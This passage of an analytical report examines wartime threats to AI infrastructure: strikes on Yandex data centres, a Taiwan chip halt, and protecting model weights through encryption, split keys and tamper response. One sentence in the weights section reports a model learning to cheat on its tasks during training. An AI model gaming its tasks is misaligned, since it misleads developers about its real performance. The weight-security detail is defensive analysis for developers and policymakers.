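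On the present evidence, the strikes badly damaged the buildings, but most of the AI hardware probably survived. Training on these machines still stopped. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were out of use for at least 18 days, and Galushkin for at least 15. The strikes also affected inference, with lasting disruption to Yandex's voice assistant Alisa and to AI chatbots.

The machines were also fairly easy to move. A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that they are three independent systems and can run in different places, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). A single cluster that fills a gigawatt campus would be much harder to move.

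### Replacing chips under sanctions

If fire or soot destroyed any of the A100s, Yandex would have to replace them through indirect and unreliable routes, because American export controls bar the sale of such chips to Russia. T-invariant's specialists thought it could take years to replace damaged Nvidia chips. This partly explains why repair forecasts range from six months to several years. The shorter forecasts are for ordinary servers and building equipment, while the longer ones assume that accelerators also need replacing.

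A data-centre fire would do more lasting harm in Russia than in a country that can buy chips freely. Amazon may have to wait for new equipment in the Gulf, but it can buy it and has promised to replace what it lost. Yandex, by contrast, has relocated computers that are about five years old, an age at which a leading American company might consider retiring them.

Other Russian companies will bear some of the cost. The Insider reports that the industry expects prices for servers and cloud services to rise, because computing capacity is scarce and owners now have to pay to protect it. Russia's AI developers were already short of chips and electricity before October.

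Sanctions had kept Russia from building anything close to the largest American or Chinese clusters, so Ukraine's drone strikes could not interrupt a leading AI project. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further but barely affect the global race. It cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

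### Whether data centres are effective targets

The strategic studies scholar Phillips O'Brien argues in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026) that the Yandex strikes are almost certainly a sign of how war is changing. He expects states to treat data centres as an "effective and legitimate strategic target" from now on, and to attack them even in conflicts short of war.

The main argument that Ukraine's strikes were effective is that they caused a lot of disruption for little effort. ABC News notes that a drone carrying a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data centre. A handful of strikes disabled a noticeable part of Russia's computing capacity and disrupted daily life for weeks. Russia was especially exposed because its own policy and Western sanctions had concentrated its important systems in domestic data centres.

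O'Brien adds that Russia is trying hard to play down the damage, which he says it does when it is really worried. This is weak evidence, because Russia would also call the damage minor if it were.

The financial effects look modest so far. Yandex's shares fell 3–4% after each of the first two strikes. Meduza's *Yandex withdraws annual revenue forecast after Ukrainian strikes on data centers* (2026) reports that on 29 October the company withdrew its forecasts for the year, including revenue growth of about 20%, and blamed the attacks, but left its long-term plans unchanged. Yandex may have been on course to miss the revenue forecast anyway. Anadolu's *Yandex Withdraws Its Financial Forecasts After Attacks on Its Data Centres* (2026, in Turkish) reports that revenue grew by only 12% in the third quarter, which ended before the first strike.

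There is even less evidence of a military effect. O'Brien mentions spillover into important areas of the war, but the documented losses are civilian and commercial. Zelenskyy suggested that the strikes had silenced Russian propaganda accounts on social media, and Collins (2026) repeated the claim in the headline *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes*, but others soon disputed it. Even a real drop in Russian traffic would be weak evidence for the claim, because an outage on this scale also cuts off ordinary users.

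The strongest warnings about the damage to Russian AI also deserve somewhat less weight. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, said the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". But he said this before Yandex reported that its supercomputers were intact, and Russia was already far behind before the strikes.

October's strikes were effective as economic harassment. They imposed costs on a large company and its customers at little expense to Ukraine, but most services were back within about a month. If Ukraine was trying to make Russia stop attacking Ukrainian data centres, outage figures can't show whether it succeeded.

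The strikes have changed how Russia arranges its computing. In November, Yandex opened new availability zones at undisclosed locations and turned on backups by default for new virtual machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. President Vladimir Putin has called for Russia to build its own "sovereign" AI infrastructure. But according to Baxtel's *Yandex Cloud Vladimir Data Center*, he has also issued a decree allowing Russian companies to run their systems in data centres abroad with approval from the FSB, the domestic security service.

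## Taiwan and the supply of replacement chips

Sanctions left Yandex with few ways to replace its accelerators after Ukraine's strikes. A war over Taiwan could put almost every AI company in a similar position, even if nobody attacked a data centre. China claims the self-governing island and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the main processor for almost every leading accelerator, and nearly all of its advanced factories are on the island.

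### From design to server

An accelerator starts as a design, usually from an American company such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD. A war in Taiwan might destroy the factories that turn the design into a working chip, but the design would survive because it is a set of files.

TSMC prints the design onto discs of silicon called wafers, then cuts the wafers into bare chips called dies. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced fabrication at about 90%. Most AI chips come from one family of TSMC processes, which perhaps only two or three plants can run, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in January 2026 that Taiwan makes 97% of high-end chips, which World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* calls a slight overstatement. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts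 the island's share of all contract chipmaking, including much simpler chips, at over 78%.

High-bandwidth memory comes from the South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung, and from Micron, an American company with some of its plants in Taiwan. Most of this supply would probably survive a war confined to the island, but AI companies can't use the memory without processors.

Packaging joins processor dies and memory into a single unit. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, combines two large dies with eight stacks of memory. TSMC's method is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a New York Times article in which analyst Handel Jones estimated that TSMC does about 95% of all advanced packaging and that its CoWoS output is about 30% short of demand.

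Finally, contract manufacturers build the packaged chips into servers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) gives Hon Hai and Wistron as examples. Both are Taiwanese but have factories in several countries, so a war would disrupt this step less than if they built servers only in Taiwan.

Packaging would be the hardest step to replace quickly. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers, according to Epoch AI. Most of the other wafers went into products such as phones and laptops. If Taiwan's factories stopped, AI companies could try to outbid phone makers for processors made elsewhere. They couldn't get more packaging this way, because they already use nearly all of it.

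### Blockade, bombardment and occupation

A Chinese blockade would stop ships and aircraft from reaching Taiwan, so finished chips could not leave and fuel, chemicals and spare parts could not arrive. Sandia National Laboratories' *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026) describes a blockade, or mass sabotage of undersea cables, as more likely in the near future than open war, and possibly just as effective at forcing Taiwan into unification.

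The factories would be intact, so the halt would last about as long as the blockade, plus the time needed to restart. TSMC makes an accelerator's processor roughly 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and packages it roughly eight weeks before. Customers might wait about four months after a full restart for new accelerators, or about two months for any whose processors were already finished.

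A power cut would also stop an undamaged factory and probably ruin many of the wafers in production. Losing the staff could do longer-lasting harm. Much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers' skill and in knowledge that only a few people have. If those people fled or died, the factories might run badly for years after the power came back.

Replacing factories destroyed by bombing could take years. TSMC chose its Arizona site in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, even though its Taiwanese headquarters and suppliers were at peace throughout. It completed the building for a second Arizona factory in 2025 but doesn't expect volume production until the second half of 2027, because it has to install the equipment and get the line to produce usable chips consistently.

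The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two very different estimates of the recovery time: that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and that world microprocessor output would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The shorter estimate looks optimistic for chip volume, since TSMC itself needs about two years to start production once a building is finished. TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that a new factory would take at least four years, and that replacing all the factories in Taiwan would take longer.

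An occupying army might capture the factories undamaged. China would still need imported equipment and the cooperation of TSMC's engineers to run them, and according to the essay, it would probably struggle to get these. Other countries would lose the supply for as long as China held the island and refused to sell. China could also offer chips from the surviving factories in exchange for looser export controls.

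Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or roughly 10% of global output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much. Both figures cover far more than AI, since they include lost trade and financial turmoil as well as missing chips. Bessent said that a blockade or the destruction of Taiwan's chipmaking capacity would be "an economic apocalypse", but gave no number.

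### How a halt would affect the world's stock of chips

If new chips stopped arriving at the end of 2026, the world would have roughly 50 million H100-equivalents of compute, assuming sales grow at their recent rate until then. Epoch AI uses this unit to count compute, so a chip that can do twice as many operations per second as an Nvidia H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that the stock tripled that year, which means about 13 million were new. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 would add about 33 million to the 20 million already sold.

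The number of chips that drop out of use each year is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts a typical lifespan at three to six years. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites critics who expect only two or three years, and a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that owners also retire chips that still work, because newer ones earn more from the same electricity. Owners would have much less reason to do that if newer chips were unavailable. According to Goedecke, the head of AWS said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server.

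The table starts with 50 million H100-equivalents and assumes that 10% of the chips in use at the start of each year go out of use during that year. It compares three cases: the supply of new chips stops completely, manufacturers keep adding 33 million H100-equivalents a year, or annual additions keep growing 2.5-fold each year.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
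|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips | 50 | 45 | 41 | 36 |
| Steady additions | 50 | 78 | 103 | 126 |
| Growing additions | 50 | 128 | 321 | 805 |

After a three-year halt, the world would still have nearly three-quarters of the compute it started with. If 25% of chips went out of service each year, it would have about 42%. Existing AI services could mostly keep running, and capacity might rise for the first few months while owners installed chips they had already received.

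The larger loss is the compute that would not get built. After three years of steady additions, the world would have about three and a half times as much compute as it would if additions stopped. If additions grew, it would have about 22 times as much. The second estimate is probably too high, because shortages of power, memory or money could slow construction even in peacetime.

A halt would also make strikes on data centres more damaging. Amazon can buy new servers for the Gulf, but during a halt it could replace a destroyed cluster only by taking chips from another site or outbidding another owner.

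Even a small supply from other countries would help. In this example, 5 million H100-equivalents a year, about 15% of the additions in 2026, would keep the stock at 50 million.

### Factories outside Taiwan

TSMC's first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips, a generation Nvidia still uses for some accelerators. The Economist's *Why Trump's MAGA AI ambitions will be still tied to Taiwan* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that about 3.5% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity would be in the United States by the end of 2025. That is roughly 3% of the world's advanced capacity. The big AI designers used about 12% of the world's total, so Arizona could have met about a quarter of their processor needs in 2025 if it had made nothing else.

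AI companies need many more processors now, so the same factory would cover a smaller share of their demand. It also supplies other customers, including Apple, which says the plant is producing more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The US government or TSMC would have to decide whose orders to drop.

TSMC is building more factories in Arizona. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company would start moving equipment into the second in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. TSMC expects volume production at the third by the end of the decade. It broke ground on a fifth on 4 December 2026 but gave no production date. According to the City of Phoenix, about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will be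 in Arizona once the factories announced before this year's expansion are complete. Most of the rest would still be in Taiwan.

For now, packaging limits how much Arizona could help. AllMind AI's *AI's next bottleneck*, which summarises a CNBC report, states that TSMC sends all its chips to Taiwan for packaging, while t.media reports that most of those made in Arizona go there. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore prevent many American-made processors from being packaged into finished accelerators.

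TSMC began early construction on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and aims to start production before 2029. In June 2026 it also signed a ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor to expand advanced packaging in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). But The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* reports plans for three more packaging plants in southern Taiwan as well.

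Intel already packages chips for Amazon and could take on some of the work. Intel and Samsung can also make advanced processors, but each has its own manufacturing process, so a designer would have to adapt a chip designed for TSMC and test it again. Even when production moves between two TSMC factories, the customer has to qualify its design on the new line.

If a war began before about 2029, these alternatives would probably slow the decline in the world's compute without restoring its growth. Later in the decade, they could plausibly supply enough chips to keep the stock from shrinking.

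### Fuel, cables and data centres on the island

Taiwan imports most of its fuel. Analysts cited by Asia Times say it has less than two months of coal and gas and six months of crude oil in stock, and they expect China to bombard these stocks in an invasion. The oil would do little to keep chip factories running, because power stations rarely burn it. Rationing could make the coal and gas last longer, but the government would have to choose between households, hospitals, the armed forces and industry.

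The closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran war disrupted 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI still expected even a long war there to have little effect on the AI industry unless it escalated dramatically. A blockade of Taiwan would be much worse, because it could stop tankers from delivering gas even to companies that can afford the higher prices.

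Taiwan also depends on undersea cables for its international internet connection. If China cut most of them, data centres in Taiwan that still had power could keep serving local users, but foreign customers would lose access. Taiwanese hospitals, banks and ministries would lose any AI service that ran abroad, even though the servers were safe. Chip factories could keep working, though TSMC might struggle to exchange design files with its customers.

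### Whether AI sites are worth capturing

Vogt and Kollars suggest in their Modern War Institute article that China might want to capture the AI data centres in southern Taiwan intact, partly as a source of leverage. How plausible this is depends on how useful the machines would be to China.

China is short of accelerators. Since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. All other countries share the remaining 18%, so Taiwan's data centres can hold only a small part of the total. That could still matter to China. If Taiwan had 1% of the world's compute, capturing all of it would increase China's compute by a tenth.

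The captured machines would be difficult to use. They would need a lot of electricity on an island short of fuel, and China would have trouble getting replacement parts from American suppliers. The defenders could also disable the servers before leaving.

Those problems make data centres a poor reason to invade the south. The data centres could still influence what an army tried to preserve once there, especially as the region also has some of TSMC's packaging plants, which are much harder to replace.

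### Whether the chip industry protects Taiwan

Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield". The theory is that China would hurt its own economy by attacking, and that the United States would defend an island it relies on so heavily.

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that American export controls have weakened the shield, because China would lose less if the factories whose best chips it cannot buy were destroyed. If China's leaders believed that the United States was about to gain an unbeatable lead in AI, they might see an attack as a way to cut off the chips behind that lead. American policy has since loosened a little. Nvidia planned to sell its H200, an older but still powerful accelerator, in China in 2026, which gives China slightly more to lose.

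Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say politics would still matter most in any Chinese decision about Taiwan. They also list reasons for restraint, including a fragile economy, doubts about whether China's armed forces are ready, and the possibility that Beijing thinks Silicon Valley is exaggerating how soon AI will match human intelligence. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* likewise says China could attack for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government had made advanced AI a priority.

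The argument that chips invite an attack also depends on whether China would gain from a halt in Taiwanese chip production. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that an invasion would damage the West's AI much more than China's and could give China a decisive advantage. The essay on war timelines presents this as less certain, because China also relies on Taiwanese-made chips, and in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling them to China and crack down on smuggling.

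The example above gives some reason to doubt that China could catch up quickly. If 72% of the 50 million H100-equivalents were in the United States and 10% in China, the two countries would start with 36 million and 5 million. After three years without new chips, the American stock would have fallen to about 26 million. To match it, China would have to make more than 8 million a year, well over its starting stock. Chips made in the United States would raise that target. A halt could still help China over a longer period if its own factories expanded faster than those in America. Chinese leaders might also value slowing the United States even if they could not overtake it.

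Two scholars proposed in the US Army War College's journal, *Parameters*, that Taiwan strengthen deterrence by threatening to destroy its own chip factories, so that an invader would know it could not capture them, insideHPC (2022) reported. The threat would work best if China wanted the factories or depended on their chips. If China aimed to deprive the United States of accelerators, destroying the factories would serve that aim. China might also doubt the threat, because a government might hesitate to destroy its country's most valuable industry.

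Moving chip production out of Taiwan could leave the island less protected by giving the United States less reason to fight for it. It could also reduce China's incentive to attack, because losing Taiwan's factories would set American AI back less. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick see the danger in the years before production moves, when Chinese leaders might feel they had to act while the United States was still dependent on Taiwan. They think the United States is unlikely to achieve any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

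Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues that closer business ties could instead reinforce the shield. Under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American semiconductor and AI-related industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit. Those investments give American companies a stake in keeping their Taiwanese partners safe. But factories in Arizona would be valuable to the United States whatever happened to Taiwan, so the investment is weaker evidence that the United States would defend the island than continued dependence on it would be. Most advanced packaging is still done in Taiwan, so that dependence will probably last at least two or three more years.

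## Model weights in a war zone

An AI model's weights are in danger when fighting reaches a building that stores them. A halt in Taiwan's chip production, by contrast, would leave existing models intact.

### When a site is hit, evacuated or overrun

A strike can destroy files, and some of Amazon's Gulf customers permanently lost data. It can also make theft easier, because a damaged building may have broken doors, disabled cameras and strangers inside. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for protecting the most valuable models from the most capable states. Anyone entering an area that holds weights would need a top clearance or an escort who has one, and guards would have to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on the type of storage. A fire crew can't wait for an escort, and nobody can guarantee those response times during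 an air raid.

An evacuation can leave machines running with no staff nearby. The owner may still be able to control them remotely and serve customers, but may not know who has entered the room.

An army that overruns the site has access to the machines, and possibly some of the staff, for as long as it holds the territory. Even if the defenders soon retake the building, the attackers may already have taken the drives.

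No theft of model weights is known to have resulted from the 2026 strikes, so estimates of these risks are based mostly on how the machines work.

### Finished models and unfinished training runs

If a missile destroys one of several copies of a finished model, the developer loses only the computing capacity at that site. But the theft of a copy from the site would harm the developer as much as a theft from its headquarters.

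Serving a model from many places also means relying on more companies. Anthropic offers its main Claude models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Feldman (2026) warns in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company could rent the server next to its target.

During a training run, the newest checkpoint may exist only at the training site, so a strike can destroy that work permanently. A thief who took a checkpoint from late in the run would have a working model and perhaps the data needed to continue training it, though continuing could take a large cluster. Much of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests comes near the end, so a stolen checkpoint might lack that protection.

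Checkpoints are also bigger than the weights alone. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. To resume training, the developer also needs the optimiser's data, which the training software uses to decide how to adjust each weight. A common setup adds a more precise copy of every weight and two running averages, each taking four bytes per parameter. The checkpoint then takes up 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes.

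The table shows how long each file would take to send if the line ran at full speed throughout.

| Line speed | Weights (2 terabytes) | Resumable checkpoint (14 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 13 days |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 100 gigabits a second | 2.7 minutes | 19 minutes |

With an hour's warning and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, staff could save the finished model but not the checkpoint. A thief using the same connection could take the model just as fast, so security teams limit how quickly data can leave. Anthropic restricts outbound transfer rates to make stealing its "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce such a limit.

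These limits slow the rescue of weights as much as their theft, so a developer that uses them has to send its copies before an emergency. Under the draft standard, larger transfers would travel on encrypted drives. This can still be fairly fast, since carrying 14 terabytes on a 12-hour journey averages about 2.6 gigabits a second, excluding the time to write and read the drives.

The amount of work a strike destroys depends on the age of the newest checkpoint stored at another site. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators loses 100,000 accelerator-hours of work for each hour of that age. Suppose the developer sends 14-terabyte checkpoints one after another at 10 gigabits a second. Each is 3.1 hours old when it arrives and 6.2 hours old just before the next one replaces it, so the developer can lose at most about 620,000 accelerator-hours, or 0.3% of a 90-day run. With a daily courier and a 12-hour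 journey, the newest copy could be 36 hours old, and the loss would be 3.6 million accelerator-hours, or 1.7% of the run. If the newest copy were a week old, the loss would be nearly 8%.

Developers can absorb the loss of a few days of training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February, after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat on its tasks. The company then resumed from an earlier checkpoint, which it could do because it still had its cluster.

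### How many copies to keep

Suppose a developer keeps k copies of its weights, and each copy has a probability p of being lost and q of being stolen over some period. If these events are independent, the chance of losing every copy is p^k, and the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − q)^k. The table uses illustrative values of 10% for p and 5% for q.

| Copies | Chance of losing all of them | Chance of at least one theft |
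|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 14.3% |

Keeping three copies instead of one makes total loss a hundred times less likely but theft nearly three times as likely. Most of the benefit comes from the second copy, which cuts the chance of total loss by 9 percentage points and adds nearly 5 points to the chance of theft. It is worth having unless a theft would do about twice as much harm as losing the model, or more. The third copy cuts the chance of loss by only 0.9 points and adds another 4.5 points to the chance of theft, so it is worth having only if losing the model would be at least about five times as bad as a theft.

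Based on these figures, two copies might be right for a leading developer, because its rivals would pay a great deal for its model. A hospital with a small model that nobody else wants should keep more.

In a war, copies of weights can't be assumed to be lost independently, just as availability zones can't be assumed to fail independently. Suppose all three copies are in the same region, and there is a 5% chance of a bombing campaign that destroys them all. Even if each copy's total chance of loss is still 10%, the chance of losing all three is just over 5%, about 50 times the figure in the table. Moving one copy to another continent would remove most of that extra risk.

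Thefts can also be linked, since one administrator's stolen password might open every copy. If each copy's own risk stays the same, the formula then overstates the chance of at least one theft, because linked thefts tend to happen together. But war probably raises the risk to each copy. Fleeing staff may copy files onto whatever is at hand, and unvetted people may enter the building. The developer may not know where all its copies are. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

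When an army captures a site, the owner can lose a copy of the weights and the enemy can gain one at the same time. The formulas treat loss and theft as separate risks, so they can't describe an event that causes both.

### Encryption and who holds the keys

Encryption eases the conflict between preserving copies of the weights and keeping them secret. If a developer encrypts the files on its drives, known as encryption at rest, a thief also needs the key to read them. This protection works without power or a network connection. Someone who seized the drives could hold them for years without being able to read the weights, unless the key leaked or someone broke the encryption method.

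Encryption works best for spare copies, which nobody needs to read until there is an emergency. A server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a busy inference site does this all day, so encrypted drives protect little if attackers capture the site with its servers still running.

Encryption also creates the risk that if a fire destroys the only key, every encrypted copy of the weights becomes useless, wherever it is stored. The developer therefore has to protect the key from both loss and theft. This is easier than protecting the weights, because a typical key is only 32 bytes long.

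One method is to split the key among several holders so that no single person can use it. Suppose five people each have a share and any three can rebuild the key. If each share has a 10% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen, independently of the others, the chance that too few shares survive is about 0.9%, and the chance that a thief collects enough is about 0.1%. If one person held the whole key, the chance of loss would be 10% and the chance of theft 5%. Splitting the key therefore protects against both loss and theft, which extra copies of the weights can't do.

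The holders need to live in different places, or one evacuation or round of arrests could affect several of them. They also have to be reachable when the developer needs the key. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people, at least one of them a specially vetted custodian, to authorise sensitive operations on weights, and suggest split keys as one way to enforce this.

An inference server may have to restart at any hour, so it can't wait for several people to unlock the model, as a backup can. Instead, it can automatically request the key from a computer in another country each time it starts. If an army captures the site, the developer can block these requests, and the servers won't be able to load the model again once they lose power.

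This arrangement depends on the connection abroad. If someone cuts the cables, a site that restarts can't get its key, and local hospitals or banks may lose a service that is otherwise undamaged. The developer could let the site keep a key for emergencies, but then a captor might find it. A compromise is a key that expires after, say, 12 hours. The site could restart during a short outage, but a captor who found the key could use it until it expired.

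Keeping the decryption key abroad doesn't protect weights while they are loaded in the servers' memory. That memory loses its contents soon after the power fails, so a strike that blacks out a site before soldiers arrive may keep the weights secret. Backup generators and batteries keep the service running, but they can also leave the weights exposed by keeping that memory powered.

### Protecting weights on running machines

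Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while a machine is using them. The hardware keeps a program and its data in a sealed area of memory that neither the rest of the machine nor an administrator can read. Before the key server releases a key, the chip sends it proof of the chip's identity and of the software it has loaded, signed with a secret built into the chip at the factory. This step, called attestation, needs power and a connection, at least at the start.

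This is useful against a dishonest landlord or a hacker who controls the host server, but much weaker against someone who has the chip, because the chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that makers of commercial chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. They also note that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory and check their code, while the draft standard would have the accelerator control both functions.

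Tamper response is meant to counter physical attack by erasing a device's keys when sensors detect that someone is opening or altering the equipment. Erasure takes only a moment and needs no network connection, but the sensors need power, so the device must have a battery in case the mains fails. The sensors must also distinguish an intruder from a nearby explosion. A false alarm does little harm if the developer has another copy of the keys elsewhere, but without that copy the developer could lose the data the response was meant to protect.

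Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection to cover every part of an accelerator where weights exist unencrypted, but they let each organisation choose the method. Chip companies need years to add features like these, so a developer can't wait until a war begins to order them.

No tamper response is certain to work against a captor who has months to study hundreds of identical machines and can ruin many of them to learn how the others work. These measures increase the time, skill and money needed to get the weights, but a state might still succeed.

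### Erasing weights and abandoning a site

The fastest way for a developer to erase encrypted weights remotely is to delete the encryption key. Overwriting 2 terabytes at one gigabyte a second takes about 33 minutes, while deleting a key takes an instant. This works only if the site has no other copy of the key and the machines also clear the weights from memory.

A remote command to erase model weights fails if the enemy cuts the connection first. If no confirmation comes back, the owner can't tell whether the machines erased the weights or lost contact before receiving the command. The command also can't erase drives that someone has already removed.

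A developer could instead program the machines to erase their keys unless they receive a signal from abroad every few hours. This would work even after an enemy cut the line, as long as the machines had power and nobody had tampered with the timer. An ordinary cable fault would also trigger it. That may be acceptable at an inference site, because the developer can send the model again, but it could destroy weeks of work at a training site that held the only copy of the latest checkpoint.

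Staff also need rules for abandoning the building. The rules should specify who may order erasure, what event triggers the order, and who decides if headquarters doesn't answer. Before erasing anything, staff should confirm that a complete copy exists elsewhere. They can then delete the encryption keys and shut down the machines, which takes minutes. They should destroy the drives only if doing so won't delay their escape.

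Rules that prevent theft in peacetime can stop staff from deleting a key during a war. If deletion takes two authorised people and one has fled, the other can't do it. The US government's general guidance on security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues build on, advises organisations to consider this risk where public safety may require an immediate response. One solution is to let one person erase a key but require several to copy or restore it. A dishonest employee acting alone could then interrupt the service but couldn't steal the model.

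Law gives little extra protection at this stage. Some states negotiate legal immunity for data they keep abroad, but an invading army may ignore it. A developer that could not tolerate the capture of its best model should therefore keep that model's weights out of any country where capture is a serious possibility, and serve customers there from abroad or with a less valuable model. Customers served from abroad would lose access to the best model whenever their international connection failed.

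### RAND's security levels and what developers say they meet

A 2024 RAND study defined five security levels (SLs) for model weights, each based on the kind of attacker that the defences should be able to stop. RAND produced it with the security company now called Irregular, whose chief executive was a co-author, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
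|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

The attacker at the top level has roughly the resources of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND said that no company could yet protect its weights from such an attacker, and that doing so would take help from national security agencies.

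Anthropic has described its own defences in some detail. Its strongest current models have AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protection, a level on the company's own scale. In its risk report of February 2026, the company said this protection was designed to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. It listed ten measures, including a second employee's approval for access to weights, limits on where cloud systems can store them, and hourly logins for the most powerful accounts. The standard excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers able to combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic had narrowed it in May 2025; before then, the only insiders it excluded were the most sophisticated ones working for a state.

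The company's next risk report, in August 2026, kept the same limits. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet withstand the most capable state attackers. It expected defending against them to get harder as it used more data centres, run by providers whose security varied. The public version of the report withheld caveats about six of the ten measures.

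*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. That may be slightly generous to Anthropic, because SL3 covers insiders and Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it defends against. The protections Anthropic describes are not meant to stop a determined state, let alone an army that has captured the building. They include defences against physical attack, but only by the kinds of attacker that ASL-3 covers.

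The commitments are also fairly loose. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and presents those plans as public goals instead of hard commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the industry recommendation names SL4, a level above the outside estimate of where companies are now.

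In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, after deciding that its exposure was growing faster than its security. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

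Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants leading developers to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the draft says they don't necessarily endorse all of it. Under the plan, a company would make the slow preparations now, such as building suitable sites and ordering suitable chips, so that it could activate the full protections within six months of deciding to. The war in the Gulf reached Amazon's buildings within two days of the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran, so a site in a threatened region would need its protections running before a war starts.

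The draft lists availability as a goal alongside secrecy, but its strictest rules make backups harder. Each group of machines with direct access to weights would have to be in a single building, with no network connection to similar groups elsewhere. A developer could keep a second group on another continent, but would have to send large files there by courier. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether long-distance links can ever be secure enough against a state to relax this rule, and ask for evidence. If long-distance links can be made that secure, a developer could send checkpoints abroad every few hours and keep the top level of protection.

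Researchers disagree about whether protection against states is worth attempting. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage grants that it is extremely hard, since attackers have huge resources and need to succeed only once, but he argues that it is still sometimes worthwhile and that weights are a good focus. RAND's newer work gives some support for focusing on weights, because they are easier to contain than the techniques behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal those techniques, and a person can reveal some of the techniques in a short conversation.

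Others think companies can't do this alone. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The case for government involvement is strongest at sites that an army might attack, because a company can encrypt its files and plan an evacuation but can't defend territory.

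## Hardening, air defence and who pays for them

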